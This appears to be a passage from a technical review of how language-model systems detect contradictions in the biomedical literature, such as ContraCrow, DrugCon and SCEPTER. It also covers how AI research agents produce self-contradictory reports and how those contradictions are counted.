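| 0.50 (0.40–0.62) | "Works" and "works" | 3.2 |

In the last row, the abstracts agree, but the effect sizes differ by more than chance would easily explain. A program that reads only the conclusions would flag the first row and miss the last.

To do this calculation, a check must extract several things for each result:

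- the estimate and its type, since a risk ratio is not directly comparable with an odds ratio or a difference in blood pressure
- the interval and its level (95%, 99% or another)
- which group is divided by which, because reversing them turns 0.80 into 1.25
- the patients, the dose, the outcome and the time point
- the name or registration number of the trial, because the formula assumes that the two results come from different patients

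If a paper gives no confidence interval, the program can calculate the standard error from the numbers of patients and events in each group, or estimate it from an exact p-value. If the paper reports only "no significant difference", the program should return "can't tell".

One pair that Li and colleagues present as contradictory has this problem. It concerns cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. One sentence links genetic variants associated with cotinine to lung cancer risk, and the other reports that cotinine was "not associated" with lung cancer risk. The second sentence gives an estimate and an interval for the link between cotinine and self-reported exposure, but not for its link with lung cancer. No program could tell from that sentence whether the study conflicts with the other one or was too small to detect a link.

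The threshold also matters when a program compares many results. If it flags every pair more than 1.96 standard errors apart, it will wrongly flag about 5% of pairs with identical true effects. Raising the threshold to three standard errors lowers this to about 0.27%, which is close to the rate needed when real contradictions are very rare.

### Explaining real conflicts away

Any two studies differ in some way, so if the last step dismisses every flagged pair whose studies differ, no flags remain. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 flagged pairs are real contradictions, and the step dismisses 90% of the other pairs but also 20% of the real contradictions. Then 170 pairs remain flagged, 80 of them real contradictions, and precision rises from 10% to 47%.

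Qwen2.5 7B showed this tendency when Hossain and colleagues reran it on 100 pairs. It named a main difference for all 100, including the 55 it had itself labelled "no conflict". In an earlier pilot, the larger Qwen2.5 72B had named one for only 35 of 100 pairs. The released data list far fewer differences than the rerun suggests, with an average of 0.35 per pair in the older version of the dataset, so the tendency did not fully carry over to the released data.

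The labelling rules also favour "contextual contradiction" over "direct contradiction" when a case is ambiguous and the studies differ explicitly. Among the 998 pairs that both models labelled, Llama labelled 66 as direct contradictions and Qwen labelled one. Many of Llama's are probably wrong, since it is also a small model and had no access to differences that appear only in the abstracts. But if even a tenth of them are right, the released labels miss most of the direct contradictions in the sample. The new test set has no direct contradictions, so a program would lose no points on it by attributing every conflict to differences in study conditions.

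Observational and laboratory studies suggested that beta-carotene helped to prevent cancer, but randomized trials then found no benefit and possible harm. Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to the difference between observational studies and randomized trials, and they point out that other differences between the people compared can distort observational results. That is a good explanation of how the conflict arose, but it doesn't make both claims true. The trials overturned the earlier answer to whether taking beta-carotene prevents lung cancer. A program that dismissed the pair as a difference in study design would hide one of the most important contradictions in the collection.

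A check should treat differences in dose or population separately from differences in the quality of the evidence. A difference in dose may allow both claims to be true. If one study is badly confounded or much too small, its claim is open to doubt, but the two claims still conflict. "Study design" in *BioDivergence* can cover both situations.

A difference in dose should count as the explanation for a disagreement only if there is some evidence that the dose matters, such as a trial that tested both doses. At a minimum, the program should quote the passage in each paper that states the condition. Hossain and colleagues told a model to assume, for example, that the two studies had taken place in the same region, and checked whether its explanation changed accordingly. Mistral-7B was right in 74.2% of 871 cases, compared with 51.6% for a fill-in template. This tests whether a model's explanation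 is consistent, but not whether the difference it names caused the disagreement.

When a difference in study conditions might explain a contradiction, it would be safer for the program to keep the pair flagged and attach the explanation ("may be due to dose") than to delete the pair. Readers can then reject a bad explanation. Developers should also use pairs of studies with closely matched conditions to measure how many real contradictions their program wrongly attributes to differences in conditions. Failed replications would be good test cases, because the second team tried to keep everything the same.

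## How complete systems perform on the biomedical literature

Few research teams have run a complete system on real papers and then checked the contradictions it flagged. The most thorough published check is of ContraCrow, a system that FutureHouse, a non-profit research organization in San Francisco, described in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (September 2024). The models behind ContraCrow are now far out of date, but FutureHouse had experts judge its output both with and without seeing its reasoning, and seeing the reasoning made a large difference to their judgments.

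### How ContraCrow works

ContraCrow takes one paper and searches the rest of the literature for anything that contradicts it.

1. It cuts the paper into pieces of up to 5,000 characters, never crossing a section boundary, and GPT-4 Turbo lists the claims in each piece.
2. In a second request, GPT-4 Turbo scores each claim out of 10 for quality and for how well it generalizes beyond the paper. Claims that score below 8 drop out.
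3. For each remaining claim, a search agent called PaperQA2 writes keyword queries, collects papers, follows their citations and ranks passages by embedding similarity.
4. A language model summarizes the best passages and scores their relevance to the claim. Up to 15 go on to the last step.
5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the claim with these passages, explains its reasoning and picks a grade from an 11-point scale.

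ContraCrow grades claims on a scale from explicit agreement (0) through lack of evidence (5) to explicit contradiction (10). The grades between 5 and 10 are possible contradiction (6), nuanced contradiction (7), contradiction (8) and strong contradiction (9). ContraCrow flags claims graded 8 or higher, so it leaves out the nuanced contradictions, which probably include many context-dependent disagreements.

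Using short passages in the last step probably helps, because the models tested in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) caught most contradictions in isolated sections of a paper but few in the full text.

ContraCrow also has the advantage of a higher base rate of contradictions than a program that compares claims two at a time. A claim may conflict with only one of thousands of others, so very few pairs contradict each other. ContraCrow checks whether anything in the literature contradicts a claim, which is the case much more often.

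### The half-and-half test

FutureHouse first tested ContraCrow on statements known to be true or false. The statements came from FutureHouse's own multiple-choice questions about details in the main text of biology papers. GPT-4 Turbo used the correct answer to turn half of the questions into true statements, and a wrong answer to turn each of the others into a false one. Each false statement therefore contradicts a published paper.

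ContraCrow had a precision of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 7% on this test, but it missed nearly half of the contradictions.

Some of these misses were probably failures to find the right paper, since FutureHouse chose questions whose answers ideally appear in only one paper. When PaperQA2 answered the original questions, it chose "insufficient information" 21.9% of the time, although some were unanswerable by design. Real contradictions might be easier to find, because several papers may report the conflicting result, but such contradictions are rarely as clear-cut as a statement with a wrong answer inserted. The test also skips the first two steps, so its recall doesn't account for contradictions missed because ContraCrow never extracted the claim.

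### 218 flags in 93 papers

FutureHouse then ran all five steps on 100 biology papers picked at random from its database. Seven failed to parse. The other 93 yielded 3,180 claims, of which ContraCrow flagged 218 (6.85%), an average of 2.34 per paper.

At a false-alarm rate of 7%, ContraCrow would flag about 223 of 3,180 claims even if nothing in the literature contradicted any of them. It flagged almost exactly that many, so the count by itself is no evidence that the papers contain contradictions.

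Five experts reviewed 100 of the flags, 20 each, to check whether they were right. For each flag, they saw the claim, ContraCrow's reasoning and the passages it cited. They agreed with ContraCrow's conclusion in 70 cases (95% interval 60% to 78%). If that share holds for all 218 flags, about 65 were false alarms, and the false-alarm rate was a little over 2%.

The 7% false-alarm rate on the test statements and the 70% of flags that experts accepted can't both hold for the same 3,180 claims. At a 7% rate, 65 false alarms would come from only about 930 uncontradicted claims, so the other 2,250 or so would all have to be contradicted. Either ContraCrow raised false alarms less often on real claims than on the test statements, or the experts accepted flags they should have rejected.

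Another test seems to favour the first explanation. FutureHouse's researchers wrote 42 statements on which, as far as they knew, nobody had published any evidence, and ContraCrow answered "lack of evidence" for 41 of them (98%). But 42 statements are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 7%, which would produce three false alarms on average and one or none about 20% of the time. The researchers also removed any statement for which ContraCrow had found evidence, which made the test easier because a program is most likely to raise a false alarm when it finds a paper on nearly the same question, with a different dose or species.

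The reported F1 of 0.82 doesn't settle the matter either. It is what a precision of 70% and a recall of 100% would give:

**F1 = 2 × 0.70 × 1 / (0.70 + 1) = 0.82**

Recall was 100% only because all 100 claims in the sample were ones ContraCrow had flagged, so the sample could not include any contradictions ContraCrow had missed. If recall were just over 50%, as in the half-and-half test, F1 would be about 0.60.

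### What experts concluded without the reasoning

FutureHouse worried that ContraCrow's explanations might sway the experts, so it also ran a blind test. Five experts judged 30 claims, of which ContraCrow had flagged 20, and at least two experts judged each claim. They received the same passages as ContraCrow, up to 15 per claim, but not its reasoning or grade.

On average, each expert's yes-or-no answers matched ContraCrow's for 60.4% of claims, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The experts agreed with one another on 75.5% of claims.

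FutureHouse doesn't report how the 60.4% agreement divides between flagged and unflagged claims, but the total limits how often the experts could have agreed with the flags. If each expert saw the same mix, two thirds of the claims were flagged. If the experts found no contradictions in the unflagged claims, they agreed with only about 41% of the flags. If they found contradictions in three out of ten unflagged claims, they agreed with about 56% of the flags. To reach the 70% of the first review, they would have had to find contradictions in almost 60% of the unflagged claims, which would mean that ContraCrow's recall was very low.

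So ContraCrow's precision on these papers may well have been about half. FutureHouse suspects that overconfidence was the main reason for the disagreement with the experts. But the experts probably caused some of it, because they had to read up to 15 passages for each claim and could easily miss a conflict without ContraCrow's explanation to guide them. One of them, who had also taken many of FutureHouse's other tests, called this the hardest task of all. Precision was probably lower than the first review found and higher than the blind test found, though the blind result is imprecise anyway because it covers only 30 claims.

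In the blind test, the experts agreed with one another significantly more often than with ContraCrow. This result doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that contradiction detection is one of three tasks on which PaperQA2 matches or exceeds experts.

### How far experts agree about contradictions

Agreement of 75.5% is low for people who read the same passages. A rough calculation shows what it implies. Suppose that each expert gives the right answer with probability a, and that their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

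**a² + (1 − a)² = 0.755**

which gives a = 0.86. By the same reasoning, a program that agrees with such experts 60.4% of the time is right about 65% of the time. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, their true accuracy is lower than 86%.

Even a perfect program would therefore appear to be wrong on about 14% of these claims if one expert supplied the labels. It would be hard to prove that a new system is more than 86% accurate without having several experts label each claim and discuss their disagreements.

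The experts also disagreed about how strong a contradiction was. On the 11-point scale, their grades for the same claim had an average standard deviation of 1.45 points, and the average correlation between two experts' grades was 0.58. ContraCrow's threshold separates a nuanced contradiction (7) from a plain one (8), and that one-point difference is smaller than the usual spread between experts. This may be why the experts in the first review were no more likely to accept flags graded 9 or 10 than those graded 8.

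Two of ContraCrow's finds show why people can disagree about what counts as a contradiction. A 2010 study linked high levels of the protein LEF1 in colorectal tumours to longer survival, and a 2011 study linked them to shorter survival. The studies conflict if LEF1 predicts the same outcome for all such patients, but each may be right about its own patients. The other find is a 1985 claim that GBP, a protein cells make in response to interferon, occurs only in the cytosol, the fluid inside a cell. Later research found it elsewhere in the cell. This is strictly a contradiction, but biologists may see it simply as an old finding that newer work has corrected.

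### Searching all of PubMed

The experts who evaluated ContraCrow judged only the passages it had retrieved, so they could not notice a contradicting paper that the search had missed. The 2025 BioGen competition is a harder test of searching. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which systems searched 26.8 million abstracts for ones that contradicted any of 194 sentences from answers to 40 health questions. The systems did very badly, as the scores in the section on candidate pairs show.

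Those results are slightly less poor than they look because of how the task was scored. The sentences come from answers that experts had curated the year before, and each already had supporting papers, so many may be true and uncontested. Under the organizers' formulas, a system gets zero for precision and recall on any sentence that no judged abstract contradicts, whatever it returns. The highest possible score may therefore be far below 100%.

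The human assessors ranked the organizers' own baseline first. It combined a standard search with SciFive, a language model from 2021. In the automatic assessment, where a language model served as judge, the baseline had an F1 of 4.67 for contradictions, compared with 8.57 for the system of Sahoo and colleagues. An LLM judge may therefore rank systems incorrectly when real contradictions are this scarce, although the human assessment covered only ten questions and 244 abstracts.

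### DrugCon

In November 2026 Lan and colleagues presented DrugCon, which is narrower than ContraCrow. It checks only the abstracts of randomized controlled trials, and only for conflicts about whether a drug works for a disease. This avoids some of the hardest comparisons, such as those between a trial and a laboratory experiment or an observational study.

DrugCon extracts each trial's conclusion and links two conclusions if they concern the same drug and disease. A language model then decides whether the linked conclusions contradict each other and, if they do, chooses the reasons from a list of ten factors, such as population, dose and outcome measure.

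DrugCon uses counterfactual reasoning to decide, which means supposing that something were different and working out what would follow. The published abstract doesn't give the procedure. With the invented drug X, DrugCon could test for a contradiction by supposing that the drug does lower blood pressure in adults and asking whether the second trial's conclusion could still be true. Or it could test whether dose explains the contradiction by supposing that both trials had used the same dose and asking whether their conclusions would still conflict.

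Lan and colleagues applied DrugCon to 224,756 abstracts and built a test set from the results. The test set contains 542 contradictory pairs from 819 abstracts, and they describe the labelling as exhaustive. Exhaustive labelling is needed to count the contradictions a program misses, but nobody searched ContraCrow's 93 papers for every contradiction.

| Difference between the trials | Share of the 542 pairs |
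|---|---|
| Outcome measures | 64.0% |
| Populations | 51.3% |
| Dose or duration | 35.6% |
| More than one factor | 75.5% |

Many of these pairs are probably context-dependent disagreements. Suppose one trial finds that drug X lowers blood pressure in people with hypertension, and another finds that it doesn't prevent strokes in such people. DrugCon would link the two because the drug and the disease are the same, but both findings can be true. Its score therefore mainly measures how well it finds trials that seem to disagree, which is useful to a doctor but easier than finding claims that can't both be true.

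DrugCon detects contradictions with an F1 of 0.744, higher than those of the rule-based programs, trained classifiers and NLI models that Lan and colleagues compared it with. If its precision and recall were equal, it found about 403 of the 542 contradictory pairs, missed about 139, and wrongly flagged about 139 other pairs as contradictory.

It is unclear whether 0.744 is an end-to-end score. It can't cover all 224,756 abstracts, because nobody has labelled them all. It may cover the whole process on the 819 abstracts, from raw text to flagged pairs, or only the decision about pairs that were already linked. The second seems more likely, because an NLI model can only be scored on pairs it is given. Lan and colleagues also used DrugCon to build the test set, so the set may lack contradictions that DrugCon's extraction or linking missed. Until it is clear what the score covers, it is safer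 to treat 0.744 as a score on supplied pairs.

In that case, how good DrugCon's F1 of 0.744 is depends on how many of the linked pairs were contradictory. If half were, a program that flagged every pair would have an F1 of 0.67, and DrugCon would be only modestly better. If one in ten were, the same program would have an F1 of 0.18, and 0.744 would be a very good result.

DrugCon's explanations are much weaker, with an F1 of 0.482. If precision and recall were equal, more than half of the factors it names would be wrong, and it would miss more than half of the right ones. An explanation such as "the trials used different doses" is a reason to look up the doses, but it isn't reliable enough to let DrugCon dismiss the conflict.

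### A system that psychologists liked

*Too much evidence, too little time* tests SCEPTER, the tool for clinicians whose flagging rule relies on text similarity, on 150 cases from a university counselling service. Most were students with problems such as anxiety, stress or poor sleep. For an average case, SCEPTER narrowed 576 papers to 53, extracted 69 claims using Gemini 3 Flash and flagged six pairs as contradictory. Five psychologists rated the contradictions 4.9 out of 5 for usefulness.

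The psychologists judged finished recommendations and did not check the pairs against labels, so a high rating doesn't show that the flags were right. SCEPTER also treats "no effect" as the opposite of any effect, so a small trial that found no significant effect counts as contradicting a larger one that found a benefit.

Another result suggests that the flags are unstable. The developers ran SCEPTER three times on one student's case, changing only the minimum relevance score a paper needed to pass.

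| Minimum relevance score | Papers | Claims | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 78 | 85 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 60 | 67 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 46 | 65 | 8 |

The developers attribute the increase to the remaining papers being closer in topic, whereas off-topic papers dilute the pool. Dilution would lower the share of pairs that conflict, but it shouldn't lower their number. If the eight pairs came from papers that had also passed the looser filters, most of them should have turned up in the other two runs. It is more likely that the model extracted or labelled the claims differently each time. The similarity scores also depend on the whole set of claims, so removing some claims can move a pair above or below the threshold.

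### Screening papers against one hypothesis

A program can compare each paper with a single hypothesis instead of comparing papers with each other. *Quantifying Scientific Consensus in Biomedical Hypotheses via LLM-Assisted Literature Screening* (Kim, Kwon and Lee, April 2026) proposes a system in which a language model reads each paper in a collection separately and decides whether that paper supports or contradicts the hypothesis. The system automates what the ManConCorpus annotators did by hand with their yes/no questions, and it also needs only one judgment per paper.

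Kim and colleagues told the model to rely on the paper it was given rather than on what it learned in training. They tested the system on BioNLI, a biomedical natural language inference task, and on several well-established hypotheses, and reported high accuracy. Combining several models made the results more stable and slightly more precise.

If the program lists contradictory pairs, misreading one paper can produce many errors. Suppose that 45 of 60 papers support the hypothesis and 15 contradict it, which makes 675 contradictory pairs. If the model misreads one supporting paper as contradicting the hypothesis, the list gains 44 false contradictions with the other supporting papers and loses 15 real ones. The tally only changes from 45–15 to 44–16. For this method, it is better to report the tally and let readers open the papers on the smaller side.

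A tally gives a small inconclusive trial the same weight as a large one, and SCEPTER's consensus score has this problem. The score divides the number of claims on the larger side by the total number of claims, so 12 supporting, six opposing and two neutral claims give 0.60, whatever the size of the studies. In *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models*, Moore, Freeman and colleagues (2026) go beyond counting and use Bayesian analysis to weigh the literature on competing hypotheses. They argue that earlier tools had not proved effective for such comparisons.

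Screening also requires someone to supply the hypothesis. If two papers agree about whether drug X lowers blood pressure but contradict each other about whether it causes falls, a program that checks only claims about blood pressure will miss the contradiction. Screening therefore suits a reviewer with a definite question, while ContraCrow can find contradictions that nobody had thought to look for.

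### A reviewer who checks every flag

There is fairly good evidence that such systems can save a reviewer time. For the 93 papers ContraCrow checked, a reviewer would have had to look at two or three flagged claims per paper instead of searching the literature for 34 claims.

Between 50% and 70% of those flags would probably be right, and a reader can dismiss a false alarm just by looking at the passages ContraCrow cites. Sosa and colleagues similarly read the highest-scoring pairs on two COVID-19 drugs.

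PaperQA2 was also affordable in 2024, at $1 to $3 per query. If each claim took one query, checking a paper cost roughly $34 to $103, or about $21 to $62 for each contradiction the experts accepted.

The reviewer should read the two passages and decide whether they contradict each other before reading the system's explanation. Experts who saw ContraCrow's reasoning accepted 70% of the contradictions it flagged, and the blind test suggests they would have accepted fewer without it. A second reviewer is worthwhile for important cases, since experts disagreed on about a quarter of the claims.

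Checking the claims a system flags doesn't reveal the contradictions it missed. If ContraCrow catches 53% of contradictions and its misses are independent, it has a 22% chance of failing to flag either claim in a paper with two contradicted claims. A reviewer therefore can't conclude from an absence of flags that the literature agrees with the paper.

### Unattended use

No published result supports letting one of these systems act on its flags without a person checking them, for example by marking papers as disputed or leaving claims out of a review. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a whole paper. If a paper makes 34 claims that nothing contradicts, a false-alarm rate of 2% gives it a 50% chance of at least one false flag. The chance rises to 75% at a rate of 4%, which is roughly what the lowest estimate from the blind test implies.

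Even a correct flag doesn't show which claim has the better evidence. ContraCrow correctly flagged the 1985 claim about GBP as contradicted by later research, but it could also start from one of the later papers and flag that paper for contradicting the 1985 claim. A program would have to weigh the evidence for each claim before acting on the flag, and none of these evaluations measured how well a system does that.

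Current models would probably make fewer mistakes than the ones ContraCrow used. To justify unattended use, a developer would have to test the whole system on papers that several experts had independently searched for every contradiction, and report the misses and false alarms per paper.

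## Contradictions in AI-written research reports and how they arise

A research agent is an AI system that looks for sources on a question and writes a report about them. The agent may combine dozens of sources and often writes the report in pieces, so the report can contradict itself even if every piece reads well. Two studies from 2026 examined such contradictions directly. Most other evidence about their causes comes from related tasks or from the way agents are built.

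### How an agent writes a report

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's work into three stages: clarifying the request, investigating it, and turning the findings into a report. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent, TVIR-Agent, in more detail. The agent's reports include charts and images.

1. **Plan and search.** The agent searches the web and writes an outline. Each section gets a title, a short summary, a list of figures to include and research notes, which record sources and their key findings.
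2. **Prepare the figures.** One component finds images. Another looks up data, compares it across sources and writes code to draw charts.
3. **Write.** The agent writes one section at a time from that section's notes, and searches again if the notes aren't enough. It also receives the titles, summaries and subsection structure of the earlier sections, but not their text.
4. **Merge.** A last component removes unused and duplicate references and renumbers the references and figures.

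The merging step doesn't compare the sections' claims. If section two gives one figure and section six another, both go into the finished report.

Other reports come from a single prompt. In *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), language models received a question and search results and wrote a report of at least 3,000 words in one go. A model working this way has its earlier text available as it writes, but it can still contradict itself.

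### Sources that disagree

When two sources conflict, an agent can choose one or describe the disagreement. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tests how models choose. Each of its 920 cases has a health question, two web documents that give opposite answers, and the answer that scientific evidence supports. The models had to reply yes or no. The table gives the share of correct answers.

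| Documents supplied | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct one only | 97.5% | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| Incorrect one only | 64.5% | 42.3% | 37.8% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 94.5% | 83.3% | 59.6% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 81.1% | 78.8% | 54.4% |

Without documents, these models scored only slightly above the 73.5% that always answering "no" would achieve. When GPT-4o was given both documents, its accuracy differed by 13.4 percentage points depending on which came first, so it changed its answer in at least 123 of the 920 cases. Neither order was better for every model, since BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B, a small biomedical model, did better when the correct document came second.

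An agent that reads the same two sources in opposite orders for two sections of a report could therefore give opposite answers in those sections. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues found the order effect in single answers, not reports, and the models they tested are now far out of date. They also required the models to answer yes or no, so the test can't show whether the models would have described the disagreement if allowed to.

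### Reporting a dispute without contradicting oneself

Describing the disagreement is often the right choice, and a report that does so isn't contradicting itself. A report contradicts itself when it asserts conflicting claims as its own. These invented passages about a fictional drug X show the difference.

| Passages in one report (invented) | Does the report contradict itself? |
|---|---|
| "A 2019 trial found that drug X lowers blood pressure. A 2022 trial found no difference from placebo." | No. Both statements about the trials can be true. |
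| Section 2: "Drug X lowers blood pressure." Section 5: "Drug X does not lower blood pressure." | Yes. |
| Section 2 describes both trials. The conclusion: "Every trial of drug X has found a benefit." | Yes. The conclusion denies a result described earlier. |

A harder case is a report that makes the two unqualified statements in the second row but cites a different trial for each. A reader who looks up both references will find an ordinary dispute between trials, but someone who reads only section 2 will think the drug works. Ma and colleagues told their LLM judge to count only conflicts that would remain if all the citations were removed, and this one would remain. Counting it seems right, because a report that only adds citations still asserts both findings. To report a dispute, the text has to attribute the findings in words ("a 2019 trial found").

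### Figures that change between sections

Suppose section 2 of a report puts yearly sales of drug X at $4.1 billion. While writing section 6, TVIR-Agent searches for the figure again and finds $4.6 billion in another source. If the summary of section 2 doesn't mention sales, the agent can't detect the conflict.

TVIR-Agent is documented to write without the earlier text, but the claim that this causes contradictions is an inference, because Ma and colleagues didn't test a version that received the full text. They removed other parts of the agent, such as the research notes and the chart generator, but report only broad scores for those versions.

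A report may contradict itself even when the model goes back to the same source. When Romanov, Bax and Niederer had models extract data from the same papers five times, about a fifth of the items were right in only some of the runs. Fan and colleagues write that agents often rely on a few sources and repeat their content across sections in slightly different words. A number could change each time it is repeated, although this too is an inference.

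### Totals, definitions and dates

Zhao and colleagues call a report internally consistent if its definitions, premises and quantities stay compatible throughout. Their rubric lists conflicting ratios, shifting definitions and self-contradiction as failures.

Their main example is a real failure from a report on income in China that divides households into nine social strata. The report assigns 1% of households to stratum 2, 10% to stratum 3, 45% to stratum 4 and about 25% to strata 6 to 9 together, for a total of about 81%. It describes stratum 5 as the lower half of 75% of all households, or about 80 million. Elsewhere it equates 10% of households with 32 million, so 80 million would be 25%, which brings the total to about 106% before adding stratum 1. But half of 75% is 37.5%, or 120 million households, which would bring the total to about 118.5%.

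Each share is plausible by itself and no two conflict, so a program that compares claims two at a time would miss the error, which appears only when someone adds up the shares. The report came from a single prompt, so writing a report in one go doesn't prevent this kind of error. The prompt banned tables, and a table might have made the wrong total easier to spot.

Mixed definitions may be part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that the report doesn't make clear whether the strata overlap, or whether every percentage is a share of the same population. If some strata overlap, the shares could all be true, and the report would be unclear rather than contradictory. Zhao and colleagues recommend stating whether the strata overlap, using one denominator throughout and checking that the shares add up to 100%.

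Their example of a shifting definition is an error that Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted into a report on open banking, a system in which banks share customer data with other companies. In the altered version, "open banking" first means little more than access to accounts, and later means almost any software connection between financial companies. It isn't a very good example, because the new text introduces the two meanings with "in its narrow sense" and "in practice", so a careful reader can tell them apart.

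Some apparent contradictions may arise because a report mixes figures from different dates, though this is an inference. If one section gives a country's population for 2020 and another gives it for 2025, and neither names the year, two correct numbers will look like a contradiction. The same can happen when an evaluation summary gives scores for two versions of a model under one name.

### Edits made in one place only

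If someone corrects a number in the results section but not in the summary, the report contradicts itself. No measurement in these studies covers such edits in AI-written reports, but Romanov and Niederer (2025), in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, observed something similar in short answers. (They have since updated the guide with models from 2026.)

Researchers gave models part of a paper and asked which protocol its authors had used to make a type of muscle cell. When the question came after the text, Claude Opus 4.6 instead described a procedure for building tissue from the cells in all ten runs. When told to reread the text, check its answer and produce a corrected version, it found the right protocol in nine of the ten runs but kept the wrong answer next to the right one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also kept its old answer.

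A report could easily contradict itself if an agent adds a correction without deleting the error. This is more likely if the two are in different sections, because the agent has to find every place that depends on the corrected claim.

### Different reports from the same prompt

Repeated runs of the same prompt can produce different judgments as well as different extracted data. Romanov and Niederer combined an introduction, a body and a conclusion from different articles and asked nine models how the parts were connected. They asked each model five times, each time in a new conversation.

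| Model | Runs in which it noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-Plus | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM5 | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 5 |
| ChatGPT-5.3-Instant | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 5 |

Four of the nine models gave different verdicts on the same text. The question was misleading because it assumed a connection existed. When the researchers also asked in the same prompt whether the article flowed naturally, all nine models detected the mismatch every time.

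These were single judgments, so they don't measure how much two full reports would differ. But a report depends on many judgments. If there are 20, and each has an independent 5% chance of coming out differently in a second run, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

Two reports that disagree for this reason may each be internally consistent. But if someone regenerates one section and pastes it into the old report, the new section may rest on different judgments from the rest and contradict it. This cause is also inferred.

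### How GPT-5.2 counted contradictions

Ma and colleagues gave 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, to six commercial products and three versions of TVIR-Agent built on different models. GPT-5.2 then counted the internal contradictions in each report.

The instructions define a contradiction as statements that "cannot all be true at the same time" and that the report doesn't reconcile. Examples include two values for the same sample size, a trend that rises in one section and falls in another, and a recommendation that goes against the report's own results. Repeating the same conflict doesn't raise the count. GPT-5.2 also had to ignore three things:

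- problems that exist only in the citations or the reference list
- whether the report's statements are true in the real world
- inconsistent terminology, unless it leads to a direct contradiction

A report gets 10 points if it has no contradictions, 9 if it has one or two, and 8 if it has three or four. The scale continues this way almost to the bottom, where a report with 18 or more contradictions gets 1 point. Ma and colleagues multiply the points by ten and average the results over all the tasks to get a system's consistency score.

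The averages can be converted to approximate numbers of contradictions. For most of the scale, a report that loses k points has either 2k − 1 or 2k contradictions. Manus-1.6 lost 0.76 points on average, so its reports averaged between about 0.8 contradictions (if 76% of them had exactly one and the rest had none) and about 1.5 (2 × 0.76). The last column of the table gives this range for each system, assuming that very few reports had 15 or more contradictions.

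| System | Overall score | Depth and breadth | Consistency | Contradictions per report (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus-1.6 | 69.7 | 62.8 | 92.4 | 0.8–1.5 |
| Grok-4.1-Thinking DeepSearch | 52.5 | 57.6 | 89.2 | 1.2–2.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro Deep Research | not scored | 63.9 | 88.5 | 1.3–2.3 |
| Genspark Deep Research | 67.0 | 70.6 | 84.6 | 2.1–3.1 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet with search | 68.7 | 70.5 | 84.0 | 2.2–3.2 |
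| TVIR-Agent (Qwen3-Max) | 73.5 | 67.5 | 83.0 | 2.4–3.4 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 61.2 | 70.6 | 80.9 | 2.8–3.8 |
| TVIR-Agent (GLM-4.7) | 72.6 | 68.2 | 80.2 | 3.0–4.0 |
| TVIR-Agent (Claude-4.5-Sonnet) | 74.4 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 3.8–4.8 |

The system with the best overall score has the worst consistency score. This is possible because consistency makes up only a tenth of the overall score, while charts and images make up half.

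Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 84.0 in the commercial product with search but only 76.2 inside TVIR-Agent. The way TVIR-Agent writes its sections could explain the lower score, but the two setups differ in many other ways, and TVIR-Agent with Qwen3-Max scored almost as high as the commercial product.

Ma and colleagues suggest that longer and more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. Their scores support the claim about detail. The three most consistent systems score lowest for depth and breadth, and the system that scores highest for depth and breadth is the least consistent. A report with more claims also has more pairs of claims that could conflict. The consistency score isn't adjusted for this, so a system can improve its score by writing less.

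Length alone may not explain the differences. In 2025, Fan and colleagues found that Gemini's reports were about seven times as long as Perplexity's, yet Gemini has the better consistency score here. The comparison is weak because the tasks and products differed.

### Whether people checked the counts

Ma and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's scores with those of twenty annotators, who scored reports from eight of the nine systems. For text quality, the two sets of scores matched on which of two reports was better, or on the two being equal, in 70% of comparisons. But consistency is only one of the five measures averaged into text quality. They report no human check of the contradictions themselves.

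GPT-5.2 also scored every report three times, with very similar results. The counts are stable, but the true numbers could be higher or lower. GPT-5.2 was told to be "as strict as possible", which probably produces false alarms. It also had to find the contradictions in a whole report at once, and models tend to miss many when they search long texts this way.

*ReportLogic* doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't count contradictions. Its annotators compared two reports at a time and chose the better one on each of eight aspects of logic, so a report could be chosen as the more consistent one and still contain several contradictions. The annotators agreed least about internal consistency, with a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.68 to 0.78 for the other seven aspects. This may be because contradictions in long reports are hard for people to find, or because most pairs of reports are about equally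 consistent, which leaves the annotators little to agree on.

So neither study provides a human-verified number of contradictions per report. People could measure precision fairly easily by checking a sample of the contradictions GPT-5.2 flagged, because it had to quote or closely paraphrase the conflicting statements and give their location. To measure recall, they would have to read some of the reports in full.

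## Checking one document for contradictions with itself

In principle, the method for comparing claims across papers also works within a single report. Parts of it are easier, because claims in one report often describe the same studies and are few enough for a program to compare every pair.

Papers that disagree often reach opposite conclusions about whether a drug works, and most biomedical contradiction classifiers were trained on such pairs. A report is more likely to contradict itself by giving different sample sizes or dates for the same study. Its author hasn't noticed the conflict, so nothing in the wording draws attention to it.

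### Links within and between papers

*Mining Inter-Document Argument Structures in Scientific Papers for an Argument Web* (December 2025) seems to test the transfer directly. Ruosch, Sarasua and Bernstein want to build an "Argument Web of Science", a map of how arguments in different papers support or attack one another. They started from 40 computer graphics papers in which annotators had marked the claims, the evidence and 1,996 links of support or attack. Of these links, 1,428 connect passages in the same paper, and the other 568 have a citation of another paper on at least one end.

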